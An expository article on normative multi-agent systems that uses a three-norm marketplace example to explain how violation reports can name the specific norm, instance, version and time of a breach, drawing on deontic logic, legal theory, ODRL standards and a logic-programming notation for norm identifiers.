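# Identifying which norm an agent violated: norms with identifiers in multi-agent systems

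## Norms, violations and the question of which norm was broken

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal by observing its surroundings and choosing actions without anyone approving each step. A multi-agent system consists of several agents in a shared environment, such as an online marketplace where sellers, buyers and couriers each send a program to deal for them. The programs usually come from different owners who want different things. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, 2008) includes this in its definition, describing agents as autonomous, meaning that each has its own objectives, and heterogeneous, meaning that outsiders may not know how an agent works inside. Regulation therefore has to address the agents' outward behaviour.

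A norm is a rule about what an agent must do (an obligation), may do (a permission) or must not do (a prohibition) in given circumstances, and the agent is able to break it. In the opening chapter of *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), edited by Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, Tina Balke and colleagues list what a complete norm of this kind contains: who acts, what they do, in what circumstances, and whether the act is obligatory, permitted or prohibited. They take this list from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright.

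An agent cannot violate a permission, so a permission is never reported as the norm that an agent broke. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan, in a survey for Villata's special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), treat permissions as exceptions to other norms. For example, a permission might allow protected personal data to be used for some purpose despite a general ban. A permission can therefore mean that an action that appears to violate a norm did not in fact violate it.

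When an agent breaks a norm, whoever runs the system needs to know which one, and the agent needs this information to change its behaviour. A norm monitor is the program, agent or institution that compares behaviour with norms and reports violations. Whether the broken norm can be identified depends largely on how much these reports contain.

### Preventing a breach and detecting one

Designers can sometimes make it impossible to violate a norm, which is called regimentation. The standard example is a ticket gate that keeps travellers without tickets off the platform. The alternative is enforcement, where the operator lets everyone through, then detects and fines those without tickets. Dastani and colleagues note that AMELI, an early platform for running electronic institutions, relied on regimentation alone. Its agents could never violate a norm, so the question of which norm an agent had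 violated could not arise.

Regimentation suits only some norms, which is a more basic problem than the usual complaint that it reduces agents' autonomy. A prohibition can often become a barrier. For example, a marketplace can refuse to print a shipping label for an unverified address. Obligations are harder to regiment, as Balke and colleagues explain, because nobody can force an autonomous agent to perform an act at a given moment. The system can only attach consequences to doing it or not doing it. Alechina and colleagues mention building the norms into the agent's own decision making, but that requires access to the agent's code, which the owner of an open marketplace doesn't have. Barriers can also fail, as when a traveller breaks the metro gate and rides anyway.

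So an open system will almost always have to detect some breaches after the fact. This requires the acts to be observable, and detection brings its own errors. For example, Balke and colleagues note that the monitor may catch violations too rarely, the norms may conflict, and an agent may block the sanction.

### An example: three norms and two orders

Suppose a marketplace has one seller agent and three norms.

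- **N1:** ship within 48 hours of acknowledged payment.
- **N2:** never ship to an unverified address.
- **N3:** after a breach of N1, refund the delivery fee within 24 hours of the missed deadline.

N3 is a contrary-to-duty norm, which takes effect when an agent has broken another norm. The monitor works from a time-stamped event log that runs to hour 72. The buyer of order 17 pays at hour 0, and the seller ships to a verified address at hour 60. The buyer of order 18 pays at hour 10, and the seller ships to an unverified address at hour 20. The marketplace acknowledges each payment immediately. The log contains no refund.

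N1 is a norm rule because it applies to every order the seller takes. The duty to ship order 17 by hour 48 is a norm instance, the application of N1 to a particular agent and situation. The three rules and two orders here give five instances rather than six because N3 never comes into force for order 18.

| Norm | Order | In force from | Deadline | What the log shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
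| N1 | 17 | hour 0 | hour 48 | no shipment by hour 48 | violation at hour 48 |
| N1 | 18 | hour 10 | hour 58 | shipment at hour 20 | compliance |
| N2 | 17 | always | none | shipment to a verified address | compliance |
| N2 | 18 | always | none | shipment to an unverified address | violation at hour 20 |
| N3 | 17 | hour 48 | hour 72 | no refund by hour 72 | violation at hour 72 |

The times follow from a definition by Alechina and colleagues, who write a conditional obligation as (*cond*, O(φ), *d*, *san*), where *cond* is the triggering condition, φ the state the agent must bring about, *d* the deadline and *san* the sanction. A conditional prohibition has P(φ) in place of O(φ). Once the condition holds, the norm stays in force until the agent obeys or violates it, even if the condition stops holding. The agent violates an obligation at the deadline if φ has not come about by then, and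 violates a prohibition when φ comes about before the deadline.

The breach of N1 therefore occurs at hour 48, not when the order ships at hour 60, and the shipment does not cure it. A monitor that dated the breach at hour 60 would put the refund deadline at hour 84 and find no violation of N3 in this log. Under this definition, the monitor also needs a history, because a snapshot taken at hour 50 shows only that order 17 is paid for and unshipped, which is a violation if the payment came at hour 0 but not if it came at hour 10.

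The three correct reports are therefore N1 on order 17 at hour 48, N3 on order 17 at hour 72, and N2 on order 18 at hour 20.

### What the word "violation" leaves out

Without identifiers, the monitor can only output "violation" at hours 20, 48 and 72. A seller that wants to improve has to guess which norm it broke, and a wrong guess makes matters worse. If it guesses that it was too slow, it will ship faster and have less time to check addresses. If it guesses that the addresses were wrong, it will hold parcels back for checking, and more of them will miss the 48-hour deadline.

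The problem is worse for N3, because its trigger mentions N1. Without a way to refer to N1, the marketplace could only write something like "after a violation, refund the delivery fee within 24 hours". Under that rule, the seller owes a refund on order 18, even though it went out ten hours after payment. Missing the refund deadline is also a violation, so a new refund duty arises every 24 hours until the seller pays.

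The one-word report comes from the logicians Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger, who proposed reading "φ is obligatory" as "not-φ necessarily implies a violation". Alechina and colleagues write this as the rule ¬φ ⇒ *Viol*. The single atom *Viol* is enough to sort a system's states into acceptable and unacceptable ones, but it doesn't show which norms an agent broke. With *k* norms, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> − 1 possible combinations of violations, or seven for three norms, and *Viol* has the same value for all of them.

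Dastani and colleagues go further and label violations in a small program for their simulated train station. Being on the platform without a ticket produces the label *viol*₁, and a sanction rule turns *viol*₁ into a fine of 10. Being on the train without a ticket produces *viol*⊥, a special label for states that the system can never enter, which is how the language implements regimentation. The subscript in *viol*₁ is a rudimentary norm identifier. It identifies the rule but not the traveller, because the facts in the program have the form "at platform" with no name attached, which is not a problem in an example with one passenger.

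The undifferentiated verdict is still used for agents that run on language models. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates marketing on social media, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery, with numbered lists of nine, eight and five norms respectively. A language model judge reads the whole list together with an agent's recent actions. It returns one score (1 for a clear violation of any norm, 0.5 if it is uncertain, 0 for no violation) and an explanation of one to three sentences. The explanation may well mention the norm, but the format does not require its number. This design is reasonable for an experiment in which the only penalty is removal from the system, but it could not implement N3.

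### Naming events and naming rules

N3 requires a way for one rule to mention another. Reification provides this by treating something as an object that a formal language can name and make statements about. The best-known case is the reification of events, which is worth examining partly because events are the wrong thing to name here.

Donald Davidson's 1967 paper on the logical form of action sentences, which appears again in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), starts from a puzzle about inference. "Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a knife at midnight" plainly implies "Jones buttered the toast". Yet if "buttered" is a relation between five things in the long sentence and between two in the short one, logic sees two unrelated predicates, and the implication has no explanation. Davidson's answer is that the verb has a hidden extra place, for an event. "Shem kicked Shaun" becomes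 ∃*x* Kicked(Shem, Shaun, *x*), or roughly: there is an event *x* that was a kicking of Shaun by Shem. Any further detail is a further statement about *x*. Pianesi and Varzi (2000), in *Events and Event Talk*, set out the same treatment for a violent stabbing with a knife:

∃*e* (Stabbing(Brutus, Caesar, *e*) ∧ Violent(*e*) ∧ With(the knife, *e*))

If there was a violent stabbing with a knife, then there was a violent stabbing, and there was a stabbing with a knife. But those two conclusions together don't imply a violent stabbing with a knife, because there may have been two stabbings. Similarly, a monitor can't assume that two reports describe the same event. "The seller shipped order 18 on time" and "the seller shipped order 18 to an unverified address" might describe one parcel, or a correct parcel and a stray duplicate.

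Critics of the analysis point out that some adverbs cannot be dropped. For example, "Jones filled the tank halfway" does not imply that he filled the tank. A rival account does without events and treats adverbs as functions that turn one predicate into another. Pianesi and Varzi find that each account does better on some sentences. This dispute is about English, whereas an event log can give each record an identifier, say *e*₃ for the shipment of order 18, and attach the hour, the address and the sender to *e*₃.

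The name of an event cannot serve as the name of a violation, because it does not settle which norm is at issue. One event can fit several descriptions. Davidson's example is a woman who swims the Channel in fifteen hours, which is slow for a crossing but fast for a swim. In order 18, *e*₃ fulfils N1 because it is a prompt response to payment, and breaks N2 because it is a forbidden delivery to that address.

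Order 17 raises the opposite difficulty. Nothing happened at hour 48, so the log has no line for it. McGinn's *The Logical Form of Omission Sentences* raises the corresponding problem for Davidson's scheme with the sentence "John omitted to butter some toast quickly in the kitchen". There is no buttering for "quickly" to describe. Similarly, a monitor that could name only events would have no event to report when an agent missed a deadline, which is how agents break obligations like N1 and N3.

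Naming the rule avoids both problems. If N1 is a term of the language, like *e*₃ or "order 17", the monitor can record Violated(N1, order 17, 48) whether or not any event took place at that hour. Other rules can then refer to this record. N3 now takes effect when Violated(N1, *o*, *t*) holds for some order *o* and time *t*, and the refund is due at *t* + 24. Order 18 no longer triggers N3, and neither does a breach of N3 itself. The notation (*cond*, O(φ), *d*, *san*) includes the sanction but not the rule's name, so it needs a fifth element.

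Naming rules also makes it possible to count violations without settling what counts as one event. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim, as Pianesi and Varzi explain, treats Brutus's stabbing of Caesar and his killing of Caesar as two events, because stabbing and killing are different relations, whereas W. V. O. Quine counts whatever fills one region of space and time as a single event. Counting violations by norm and order does not require choosing between these views, but it still depends on what counts as one norm.

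### Which norm, which instance, which agent, and whether to blame

A report can give the correct norm identifier, such as N1, and still be wrong about which instance of the norm was broken. N1 governed both orders, and the seller complied with it for order 18, so "the seller broke N1" is true but is not enough to determine which buyer should get the refund.

Even when the norm and the instance are certain, the log may not show which agent broke the norm. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a rule against more than eight people in an elevator. When a ninth person steps in, the norm and the occasion are clear, but it is debatable whether the ninth person broke the rule or all nine did. Omissions can also be hard to attribute. If the seller in the example had handed its packing to a warehouse agent, the log would not name either agent as responsible for the missing shipment at hour 48.

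Balke and colleagues observe that agents who know a rule also know that others can hold them to account for breaking it, but agents may also be accountable for rules they did not know. The designer decides whether ignorance should affect blame. If it should, the designer must find out what the agent knew, which is difficult without access to its knowledge base. Such access was at least conceivable in older systems. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, contrast classic agents, which run on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, with agents whose behaviour comes from a language model's training and whose knowledge nobody can easily inspect. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) similarly criticises the field's usual definition of a norm because it presupposes a cognitive mechanism that the experimenter built into the agents, whereas the mechanism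 in language models may be unknown.

None of this changes the other three answers. A couriers' strike might excuse the seller for order 17, but the correct report would still be N1, order 17, hour 48.

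## Deciding what counts as one norm and labelling it

Unlike N1, N2 and N3, the terms of a real marketplace are rarely already divided into separate norms. A single sentence may contain two duties, and a duty may be spread over several clauses. Designers have to decide where each norm begins and ends before they can attach identifiers, and this decision affects how many violations the monitor counts.

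### Bentham and Raz on what makes one law

In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, Jeremy Bentham explains that he stopped work on the book around 1780 partly because he could not say what the "identity and completeness of a law" consisted in. He thought that to answer this he would have to survey a complete body of law, and no country had one. Most English law was common law, which had no known author or fixed wording, so anyone who wanted a complete example would have to write it. Marketplace operators have an easier task because they write the whole rulebook themselves.

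In the note that ends the volume, Bentham distinguishes a law from a statute. A statute is whatever the legislature passes at one time, even if it only changes an "and" to an "or" in an earlier statute. A law is a unit of meaning, which may take up part of a statute or be spread over several. Clause numbers identify parts of statutes, but a norm identifier should identify a law. Bentham treats "Let no man steal" and the instruction to the judge to hang thieves as separate laws because they command different acts from different people. By this test, N1 and the fine for breaking N1 are two norms, although the notation (*cond*, O(φ), *d*, *san*) writes them as one. N3 is also separate from N1, because refunding a fee is a different act from shipping a parcel, even though the seller owes both.

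In *The Concept of a Legal System* (1970), Joseph Raz treats the boundaries between laws as something the theorist chooses, and proposes requirements that a good choice should meet. Some of these are limits. Laws should not stray far from the ordinary idea of a law without good reason, and they should not be repetitive or redundant. The other requirements are aims that the theorist has to balance. Laws should be fairly simple and fairly self-contained, each kind of situation in which the law guides conduct should ideally be the core of one law, and the division should make the important connections between laws clear.

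Making a norm self-contained makes it less simple. A self-contained law against theft would include every rule about how people acquire property, because taking something you own is not theft. A self-contained N2 would likewise include the whole procedure for verifying an address. It is better to put that procedure in a separate definition that N2 mentions. This keeps N2 short, although N2 then depends on the definition.

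Raz's requirements are for theorists describing a legal system, so they don't determine how finely a monitor should divide its norms. To decide that, the designer also has to consider what the offender will do with the label.

### How splitting and merging change the count

Suppose the marketplace merges N1 and N2 into one obligation, M: "ship every order to a verified address within 48 hours of acknowledged payment". The seller broke M for order 17 by shipping late and for order 18 by using an unverified address. Both reports carry the same label, so the seller must again guess whether to ship faster or check addresses more carefully. If N3 refers to M instead of N1, the seller also owes a delivery refund on order 18, even though it shipped that order on time.

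The merger changes when the violation occurs. N2 is a prohibition, and the seller breaks it at hour 20, when the parcel leaves. M is an obligation, and the seller breaks it only if no parcel has gone to a verified address by the deadline, which is hour 58 for order 18. M is weaker than N1 and N2 together, because a second parcel sent to a verified address at hour 50 would satisfy M even though the first had gone to an unverified one.

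Other ways of dividing norms change how many violations are counted but not who complies. In standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation and permission, O(*p* ∧ *q*) is equivalent to O*p* ∧ O*q*, and a prohibition of *p* ∨ *q* is equivalent to a prohibition of *p* together with a prohibition of *q*. A duty to "ship the parcel and send a tracking number" can therefore be written as one norm or two. A seller who does neither commits one violation in the first case and two in the second. An obligation to do *p* or *q* can't be split this way, because splitting "refund or replace" into two duties would require the seller to do both.

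A norm can also be split too finely. Suppose the marketplace replaces N2 with N2a, "never ship to an address missing from the postal register", and N2b, "never ship to an address the buyer has not confirmed". If the address on order 18 fails both checks, one parcel produces two violations, and a fixed fine per violation doubles. This may still be a good division, because the seller corrects the first fault by consulting the register and the second by writing to the buyer. Dividing N2 into "never ship to an unverified address on weekdays" and the same rule for weekends would avoid double counting, but the seller would learn nothing useful from it. A reasonable rule is to give two breaches different identifiers when they need different corrections, and to set fines separately so that they don't depend on how finely someone divided the text.

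Software can change where one rule ends and another begins without anyone noticing. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (2026) treats a rule as a set of constraints that must all hold, and puts policies into a normal form so that a program can compare them. Two policies that give the same verdict on every log are equivalent for this comparison, but they may divide their requirements into rules differently, so replacing one with the other could change which rule a violation report names. A monitor that works from normalised rules therefore needs a table linking each one to the identifier of the rule it came from.

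### What existing formats name

Robert van Kralingen's norm frame, which he developed in the 1990s for modelling statutes, has eight slots: a norm identifier, the type of norm, its source, its scope, its conditions of application, the person it addresses, its modality (such as "ought" or "may") and an act identifier. The act identifier points to a separate description of the act, so two norms, N1 and N2, can both concern "shipping an order" without repeating its description. The frame describes norms for people who build legal knowledge systems and has no evaluator, so a violation report includes the norm identifier only if the system's builder puts it there.

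LegalRuleML, a standard for marking up legal rules from the industry consortium OASIS, gives statements *keys*, which other statements can refer to with a *keyref*. This is enough to express N3's dependence on N1. It also has elements that link rules to passages of legal text, and these links can be many-to-many, as Bentham's distinction requires. LegalRuleML is likewise a notation for rules, so the norms a report can name depend on the reasoning engine and on whether the keys are kept when the rules are translated into the engine's language.

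The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for stating what people may, must or must not do with data and other digital content. W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* (2018) requires every policy to have an identifier, called a *uid*. *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* also lists *uid* as a property of rules, but it is optional for them. A policy with unlabelled rules is therefore valid, and a report about it may be able to identify only the policy as a whole.

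Salas, Pareti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL*, define violation for the policy as a whole. A log violates a policy if at least one of these holds:

- some event matches none of the permissions;
- some event matches a prohibition;
- some obligation has no event that matches it.

The definition gives a yes or no, like Anderson's *Viol*, but a program applying it could also return the identifier of a breached prohibition or obligation. A breach of a prohibition involves an event and a rule, and a breach of an obligation involves a rule but no event. When an event is a violation because it matches no permission, there is no rule to name. In an example from Salas and colleagues, Bob reads a book before a certain time, as the policy obliges him to, but he still violates the policy because its only permission is for Alice to print a picture.

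Bob broke an unwritten norm, "do nothing that no permission covers", so reporting that he broke Alice's permission would be misleading. A designer who wants useful reports should write that norm down and label it. The alternative is to add a permission that matches every event, which Salas and colleagues suggest for systems that allow whatever they don't prohibit. The marketplace would need one or the other, because otherwise the seller would commit a violation every time it shipped a parcel.

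W3C's draft *ODRL Formal Semantics* describes how evaluators should behave and works at the level of the rule. For each prohibition, the evaluator computes whether it is active and whether an action has violated it. The draft's examples also give identifiers to the constraints inside rules. In one, somebody asks to distribute a document in 2019 under a permission that expired at the start of 2018, and the evaluator's results show that constraint A1 was not satisfied. Labelling constraints can avoid some of the difficulties with granularity, because a designer can keep a norm whole and still tell the offender which part of it failed. Such labels would also help with prohibitions that list several actions. In the draft, any one of those actions violates the prohibition, so the rule's identifier alone does not show what the agent did. As of April 2026, the section meant to define the evaluation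 report contained only a note that it had yet to be written.

In *Interoperable Interpretation and Evaluation of ODRL Policies*, Slabbinck, Rojas Meléndez and colleagues (2025) proposed the Compliance Report Model, a format meant to fill this gap. A report lists the rules of a policy, whether each is active, and why. The format's documentation, SolidLabResearch's *ODRL Compliance Report Model* (2024), has a table that maps a rule's state to a verdict of "violated", "fulfilled" or "not-set". For example, an active prohibition is violated when someone performs the action, and an active duty is violated once it is known that nobody can perform the action any more.

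Two entries in this table would cause trouble in the marketplace. Under the first, an inactive permission counts as violated if someone performs the action. Suppose one permission lets couriers read buyers' addresses and another lets the fraud team read them. When a courier reads an address, the fraud team's permission is inactive because the courier isn't on the team, so on a literal reading of the table it is "violated", although the courier did nothing wrong. Under the second, an inactive duty is always "not-set". If the designer writes N1's deadline as a constraint, the constraint stops holding at hour 48 and the duty becomes inactive. A report produced at hour 50 would then contain the right identifier but no violation.

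Two evaluators may reach different verdicts on a rule even when they use the same identifier for it. *May the FORCE be with you?* (Slabbinck, Rojas Meléndez and colleagues, 2025) lists eight ODRL evaluators and reports that existing evaluators cannot enforce policies consistently with one another because ODRL lacks agreed semantics. A report that names a rule should therefore also name the evaluator and its version.

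### When N1 changes from 48 to 36 hours

Suppose the marketplace shortens the shipping deadline to 36 hours. It could edit the text and keep the name N1, but then an earlier report such as "N1, order 17, hour 48" would puzzle anyone who looked up N1 and found a 36-hour deadline. Or it could retire N1 and call the new rule N4. Every report would then be clear, but N3 refers to N1, so late sellers would owe no refund until someone rewrote N3. The marketplace would also miss some repeat offenders, because a seller who was late once before the change and once after it would have broken two different norms once each.

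A version number avoids both problems. N3 can refer to any version of N1, while the report specifies N1 version 2. A new identifier makes more sense when the amended rule requires a different act, such as handing parcels to the marketplace's own warehouse, because the old label would lead the seller to make the wrong correction. Some cases between these will be hard, and Raz's requirements suggest giving ordinary usage some weight in deciding them. Most sellers would say that the deadline had changed, not that the marketplace had replaced one duty with another.

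The marketplace also has to decide which orders the new version covers. If it makes the change at hour 40 and applies it to all open orders, the deadline for order 17 is hour 36, which has already passed. The obvious solution is to fix the version when the buyer pays, so that orders 17 and 18 stay under version 1. (The formal test of whether a norm was in force belongs with the rule's own notation.)

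Retroactive change is harder because it affects findings the monitor has already made. Suppose the log also contains an order 19, paid for at hour 4 and shipped to a verified address at hour 44, again with no refund. At hour 72, the marketplace announces that the 36-hour deadline has applied since hour 0.

| Order | Paid | Shipped | Violations with 48 hours | Violations with 36 hours from hour 0 |
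|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | hour 0 | hour 60 | N1 at hour 48, N3 at hour 72 | N1 at hour 36, N3 at hour 60 |
| 18 | hour 10 | hour 20 | N2 at hour 20 | N2 at hour 20 |
| 19 | hour 4 | hour 44 | none | N1 at hour 40, N3 at hour 64 |

The seller did everything required for order 19 and now has two violations. The second is particularly unfair because the refund was due by hour 64, eight hours before anyone had reason to think the seller owed it. A contrary-to-duty norm can therefore add further violations to those a retroactive change causes directly.

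*When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?* (King, Dignum and Jonker, 2016) presents a formal model in which each rule has an identifier. An event mod(*op*, *id*, *t*) switches the rule *id* on or off from time *t*, which may lie in the past. A successful change creates a new version of the whole rule set, and the model recomputes the history under that version from the same starting state. Earlier versions become obsolete but stay in the model, so it can still be used to work out what the seller owed at hour 40 under either the rules in force then or the later rules.

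Their main example follows a UK resident who belongs to a business partnership in Jersey. A rule called tax0 obliges the resident to pay tax. After a court challenge, the government retroactively replaces it with tax1, which covers only UK partnerships, and the past obligation disappears. The government then introduces tax2, which restores the tax but does not create past obligations that were absent under tax1. Finally, it goes back to tax0, and the original obligation returns. The resident's obligations at one moment in the past have changed more than once, although the facts of the case have stayed the same.

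A violation report should give the version of the norm, the time of the breach and the time of the finding. After a retroactive change to the norm, the monitor can issue a new report that refers to the old one and supersedes it. Overwriting the old report would hide the change. With both reports, the seller can see why an order that was compliant last week is now a violation, or why the marketplace has withdrawn a finding that once justified a fine.

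The power to amend can also change retroactively. In another of their examples, a monarch makes a law that all fences must be white, and parliament later cancels the monarch's power to make laws, effective from a date before the fence law was made. This cancels the fence law too, so any report that someone broke it loses its basis. A record of who changed N1 and under which rule would let the marketplace find the reports affected by such a change.

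King and colleagues also model a ban on retroactive criminalisation, based on the European Convention on Human Rights. A change is allowed only if it gives nobody a past obligation that they did not have under the previous version. The marketplace could adopt the same test for past violations, and the 36-hour rule would fail it. Order 19 alone would make the rule fail, and so would order 17, because the new rule puts it in breach from hour 36 instead of hour 48.

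Under this ban, the country in their tax example ends up with no tax rule when the government tries to replace tax2 with tax0. The model treats the replacement as two events. Switching tax2 off succeeds because it creates no past obligation, but switching tax0 on fails because it would create one. The marketplace could similarly lose its shipping deadline if it handled its amendment as the removal of one norm and the addition of another. If it instead treats the amendment as a single change from N1 version 1 to N1 version 2, the change either succeeds or leaves the 48-hour rule in place.

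## Writing a rule that carries its own identifier

An identifier such as "N1 version 1" helps the seller only if the monitor's report includes it. A monitor derives its conclusion from a rule and a log, and in many notations the conclusion omits the rule's name. Akinkunmi and Babalola (2018), in *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming*, propose a notation that includes the name in the conclusion. They write norms as logic programs, which are collections of rules of the form "conclusion if conditions" that a computer can run. N1 is based on an example they use to criticise other notations. They don't encode that example in their own notation, but their paper provides everything needed to do so.

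### Clock times and situations

Akinkunmi and Babalola divide the norms in earlier notations into two kinds. A low-level norm tells the agent what to do and at what clock time, as in "ship order 17 by hour 48" or "no parking here between 10 am and 5 pm". A high-level norm describes the circumstances that create the duty and sets the time of the act relative to them. Their example is a ban on parking from the moment it starts raining until 15 minutes after it stops.

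They object that an agent with only low-level norms lacks autonomy, because an outside system has to keep telling it what it owes and when. A seller that has N1 can watch for payments and work out its own deadlines. The objection is fair against a system that hands out norm instances without the reasons for them, such as "ship order 17 by hour 48". It is weaker against the daytime parking ban, since any agent with a clock can apply that.

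Low-level norms can also let an old act discharge a new duty, if the duty consists only of an act and a deadline. Suppose a garage must repair a car within four days of its arrival. If the monitor only checks for a repair of that car before the deadline, it will accept last month's repair. Akinkunmi and Babalola find this flaw in a later notation by King and colleagues, obl(*a*, *d*), where *a* is the act and *d* the deadline. The solution is to tie the repair to this particular arrival, which requires a way to refer to the arrival.

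### What a norm instance contains

In their notation, a norm instance is a relation between five things:

```
NormPos(agent, normative fluent, situation, time constraint, norm identifier)
```

The normative fluent is the duty. For example, obl(ship(17)) is an obligation to ship order 17, and pro(ship(17)) is a prohibition on shipping it. Adding ~ in front of either makes it a permission, so ~pro(ship(17)) permits the seller to ship and ~obl(ship(17)) permits it not to. The term ship(17) stands for a type of action. Sending the parcel at hour 60 is a particular action of that type, and the function *timeA* gives the interval it occupies.

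A situation is a state of the world with a time frame, which the function *timeS* returns. A situation may be as short as an acknowledgement of payment or as long as a semester. Holds(*f*, *s*) means that *f* partially describes *s*, so *f* is one of the things true in it. Holds\*\*(*f*, *s*) means that *f* completely describes *s*, so nothing is true in *s* except what *f* implies. If "this class is taking place" completely describes a situation, exactly one agent in it has the role of teacher and at least one has the role of student, but nothing follows about the weather. Whenever *f* partially describes a situation, the axioms guarantee that *f* completely describes another situation with the same time frame.

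This distinction matters when two events happen at the same time. Under the axioms, an event describes every situation that has exactly the same time. If the marketplace acknowledges the payments for orders 21 and 22 in the same hour, both acknowledgements partially describe both situations. A rule that used Holds would then derive two duties from each situation, and a late shipment of order 21 would produce two reports, one of them under the payment for order 22. With Holds\*\*, the designer can tie each situation to one payment.

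The time constraint relates the interval of the action to the interval of the situation. B and E stand for the beginning and end of an interval, and tdisp(E, 48) is the point 48 time units after the end. The functions eq, lt, le, gt and ge compare a point in the action, given first, with a point in the situation. For example, with hours as the unit, le(E, tdisp(E, 48)) means that the action ends no later than 48 hours after the situation ends. The designer can combine constraints with *and*, *or* and *not*. The language can express both qualitative relations between intervals, such as "before" or "overlaps", and exact durations. In one example, a robot must start sweeping after the snow stops but no more than four time units later.

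N1 then looks like this:

```
NormPos(a, obl(ship(o)), s, and(ge(B, E), le(E, tdisp(E, 48))), N1) if
    Holds**(occurring(e), s)
    and EventType(e, PaymentAcknowledged(o))
    and Holds(role(a, Seller(o)), s)
```

In words, if *s* is the situation in which the marketplace acknowledges payment for order *o*, and *a* is the seller of that order, then *a* must ship it after the acknowledgement and within 48 hours. The last term in the conclusion is the constant N1, so every instance a program derives from this rule ends in N1. Akinkunmi and Babalola call this "rule reification", by analogy with Davidson's extra argument place for events.

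The condition ge(B, E) prevents an earlier act from discharging the duty, and it is easy to forget. Their encoding of a tax rule, OBLTAX1, obliges taxpayers to pay within the first 31 days of the year. But the constraint sets only a latest date, and the action type *pay-tax* doesn't specify a year. Anyone who has ever paid tax therefore satisfies the rule in every later year, which is the same flaw they criticise in deadline notations. Adding ge(B, B) would fix this by preventing the payment from beginning before the year does.

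Their rule for teachers, OB101, has the opposite problem. It requires a teacher to arrive "on time or not later than 10 minutes" into the class, but the constraint accepts only arrivals in the first ten minutes of class. A teacher who comes five minutes early therefore violates OB101, and the report would contain the right identifier even though the teacher did nothing wrong.

The 2018 paper supports its proposal with worked encodings like these, covering teachers, students, exam candidates and confidential documents, but it contains no experiments. Running the encodings on even a small log would probably have exposed both errors.

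### Deriving the report for order 17

An agent can violate a norm only while the norm is in force. Akinkunmi and Babalola record the dates of enactment and repeal as facts about the identifier, which they could not do if the rule had no name. Their validity axiom is:

```
Validwrt(n, s) if
    Enact-at(n, t) and t ≤ begin(timeS(s))
    and there is no t1 with t ≤ t1 ≤ end(timeS(s)) and Repeal(n, t1)
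```

A norm is valid for a situation if the legislator enacted it by the time the situation began and did not repeal it before the situation ended. For N1, this fixes the version at payment, so order 17 stays under version 1 even if the marketplace shortens the deadline at hour 40.

The axiom works less well for long situations. Another of the paper's rules obliges students to register within a month of the start of the semester, and its situation is the whole semester. If the university repeals the rule in the third month, students who missed the deadline in the first month are no longer in violation under the axiom. The axiom also doesn't match the paper's earlier statement that the norm must be valid when the violation takes place. If the marketplace abolished N1 at hour 40 without replacing it, the axiom would still allow a finding that the seller broke it at hour 48.

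The violation axioms, with some variables corrected and renamed, are:

```
Violate(a, n, s) if                        (obligations)
    NormPos(a, obl(y), s, c, n)
    and Validwrt(n, s)
    and there is no action x such that
        Type-of-Action(x, y) and Actor(a, x)
        and Satisfy-Cons(timeA(x), timeS(s), c)

Violate(a, n, s) if                        (prohibitions)
    NormPos(a, pro(y), s, c, n)
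    and Validwrt(n, s)
    and there is an action x such that
        Type-of-Action(x, y) and Actor(a, x)
        and Satisfy-Cons(timeA(x), timeS(s), c)
```

*Satisfy-Cons* checks whether two intervals meet a constraint. It breaks a compound constraint into parts and turns each into a comparison of two numbers. The conformance axioms reverse the last condition, so an agent conforms to an obligation if a suitable action exists and to a prohibition if none does.

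With the log complete to hour 72, the derivation for order 17 has four steps:

1. The acknowledgement at hour 0 completely describes a situation, *s*<sub>17</sub>. The rule for N1 gives NormPos(seller, obl(ship(17)), *s*<sub>17</sub>, *c*, N1), where *c* is the time constraint.
2. The marketplace enacted N1 before hour 0 and has not repealed it, so N1 is valid with respect to *s*<sub>17</sub>.
3. The log contains one shipment of order 17, at hour 60. It meets the first half of *c*, because 60 is at least 0, but not the second half, because 60 is more than 48.
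4. No other action in the log is a shipment of order 17, so Violate(seller, N1, *s*<sub>17</sub>) follows.

For order 18, the shipment at hour 20 falls between hour 10 and hour 58, so the program derives Conform(seller, N1, *s*<sub>18</sub>). The reports now identify both the norm and the instance. A buyer who asks about a refund can look up the situation to find the order.

As printed, the axioms would not give these results. In the obligation axiom, the duty concerns an action of type *act-type*, but the negated condition refers to an action of type *a-type*, a variable that appears nowhere else. Under the usual logical reading of a free variable, the seller breaks N1 if there is any type of action it did not perform in time. Order 18 would count as a breach because, for example, the seller did not refund it. In Prolog, a logic programming language, the negated condition would instead mean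 that the seller performed no action of any type within the period. The seller shipped order 18 at hour 20, within the 48 hours for order 17, so the breach on order 17 would not be detected.

The prohibition axiom has two slips. It uses *p* for the agent under the prohibition and *a* for the agent who acts, so they need not be the same agent. One of the paper's rules bars exam candidates from arriving more than 30 minutes after the start, and under the printed axiom an invigilator who arrives 40 minutes after the start violates that rule. The axiom also applies *timeA* to the agent instead of the action, but an agent has no time interval. The neighbouring conformance axioms use the variables correctly, so there is little doubt about what Akinkunmi and Babalola meant.

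The corrected conclusion, Violate(*a*, *n*, *s*), still has no argument for the action. If the seller sent two parcels for order 18 to the unverified address, the program would derive the same fact twice, and anyone counting distinct facts would find only one violation of N2.

### Whether an implication can have a name

Akinkunmi and Babalola say that earlier high-level notations could not do this. In those notations, the condition of the norm stands on one side of an implication and its effect on the other, which they say makes it "impossible to give an identity" to the norm. One of their targets is Governatori, Rotolo and Sartor (2005), in *Temporalised Normative Positions in Defeasible Logic*, who combine times with duties in defeasible logic, a logic whose rules hold unless contrary evidence defeats them. In that style, N1 becomes

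PayAck(*o*) : *t* ⇒ Obl(supply(*o*)) : *t* + 48

A program can use this to find that the seller failed in its duty to supply order 17. According to Akinkunmi and Babalola, it cannot represent the fact that the seller broke N1.

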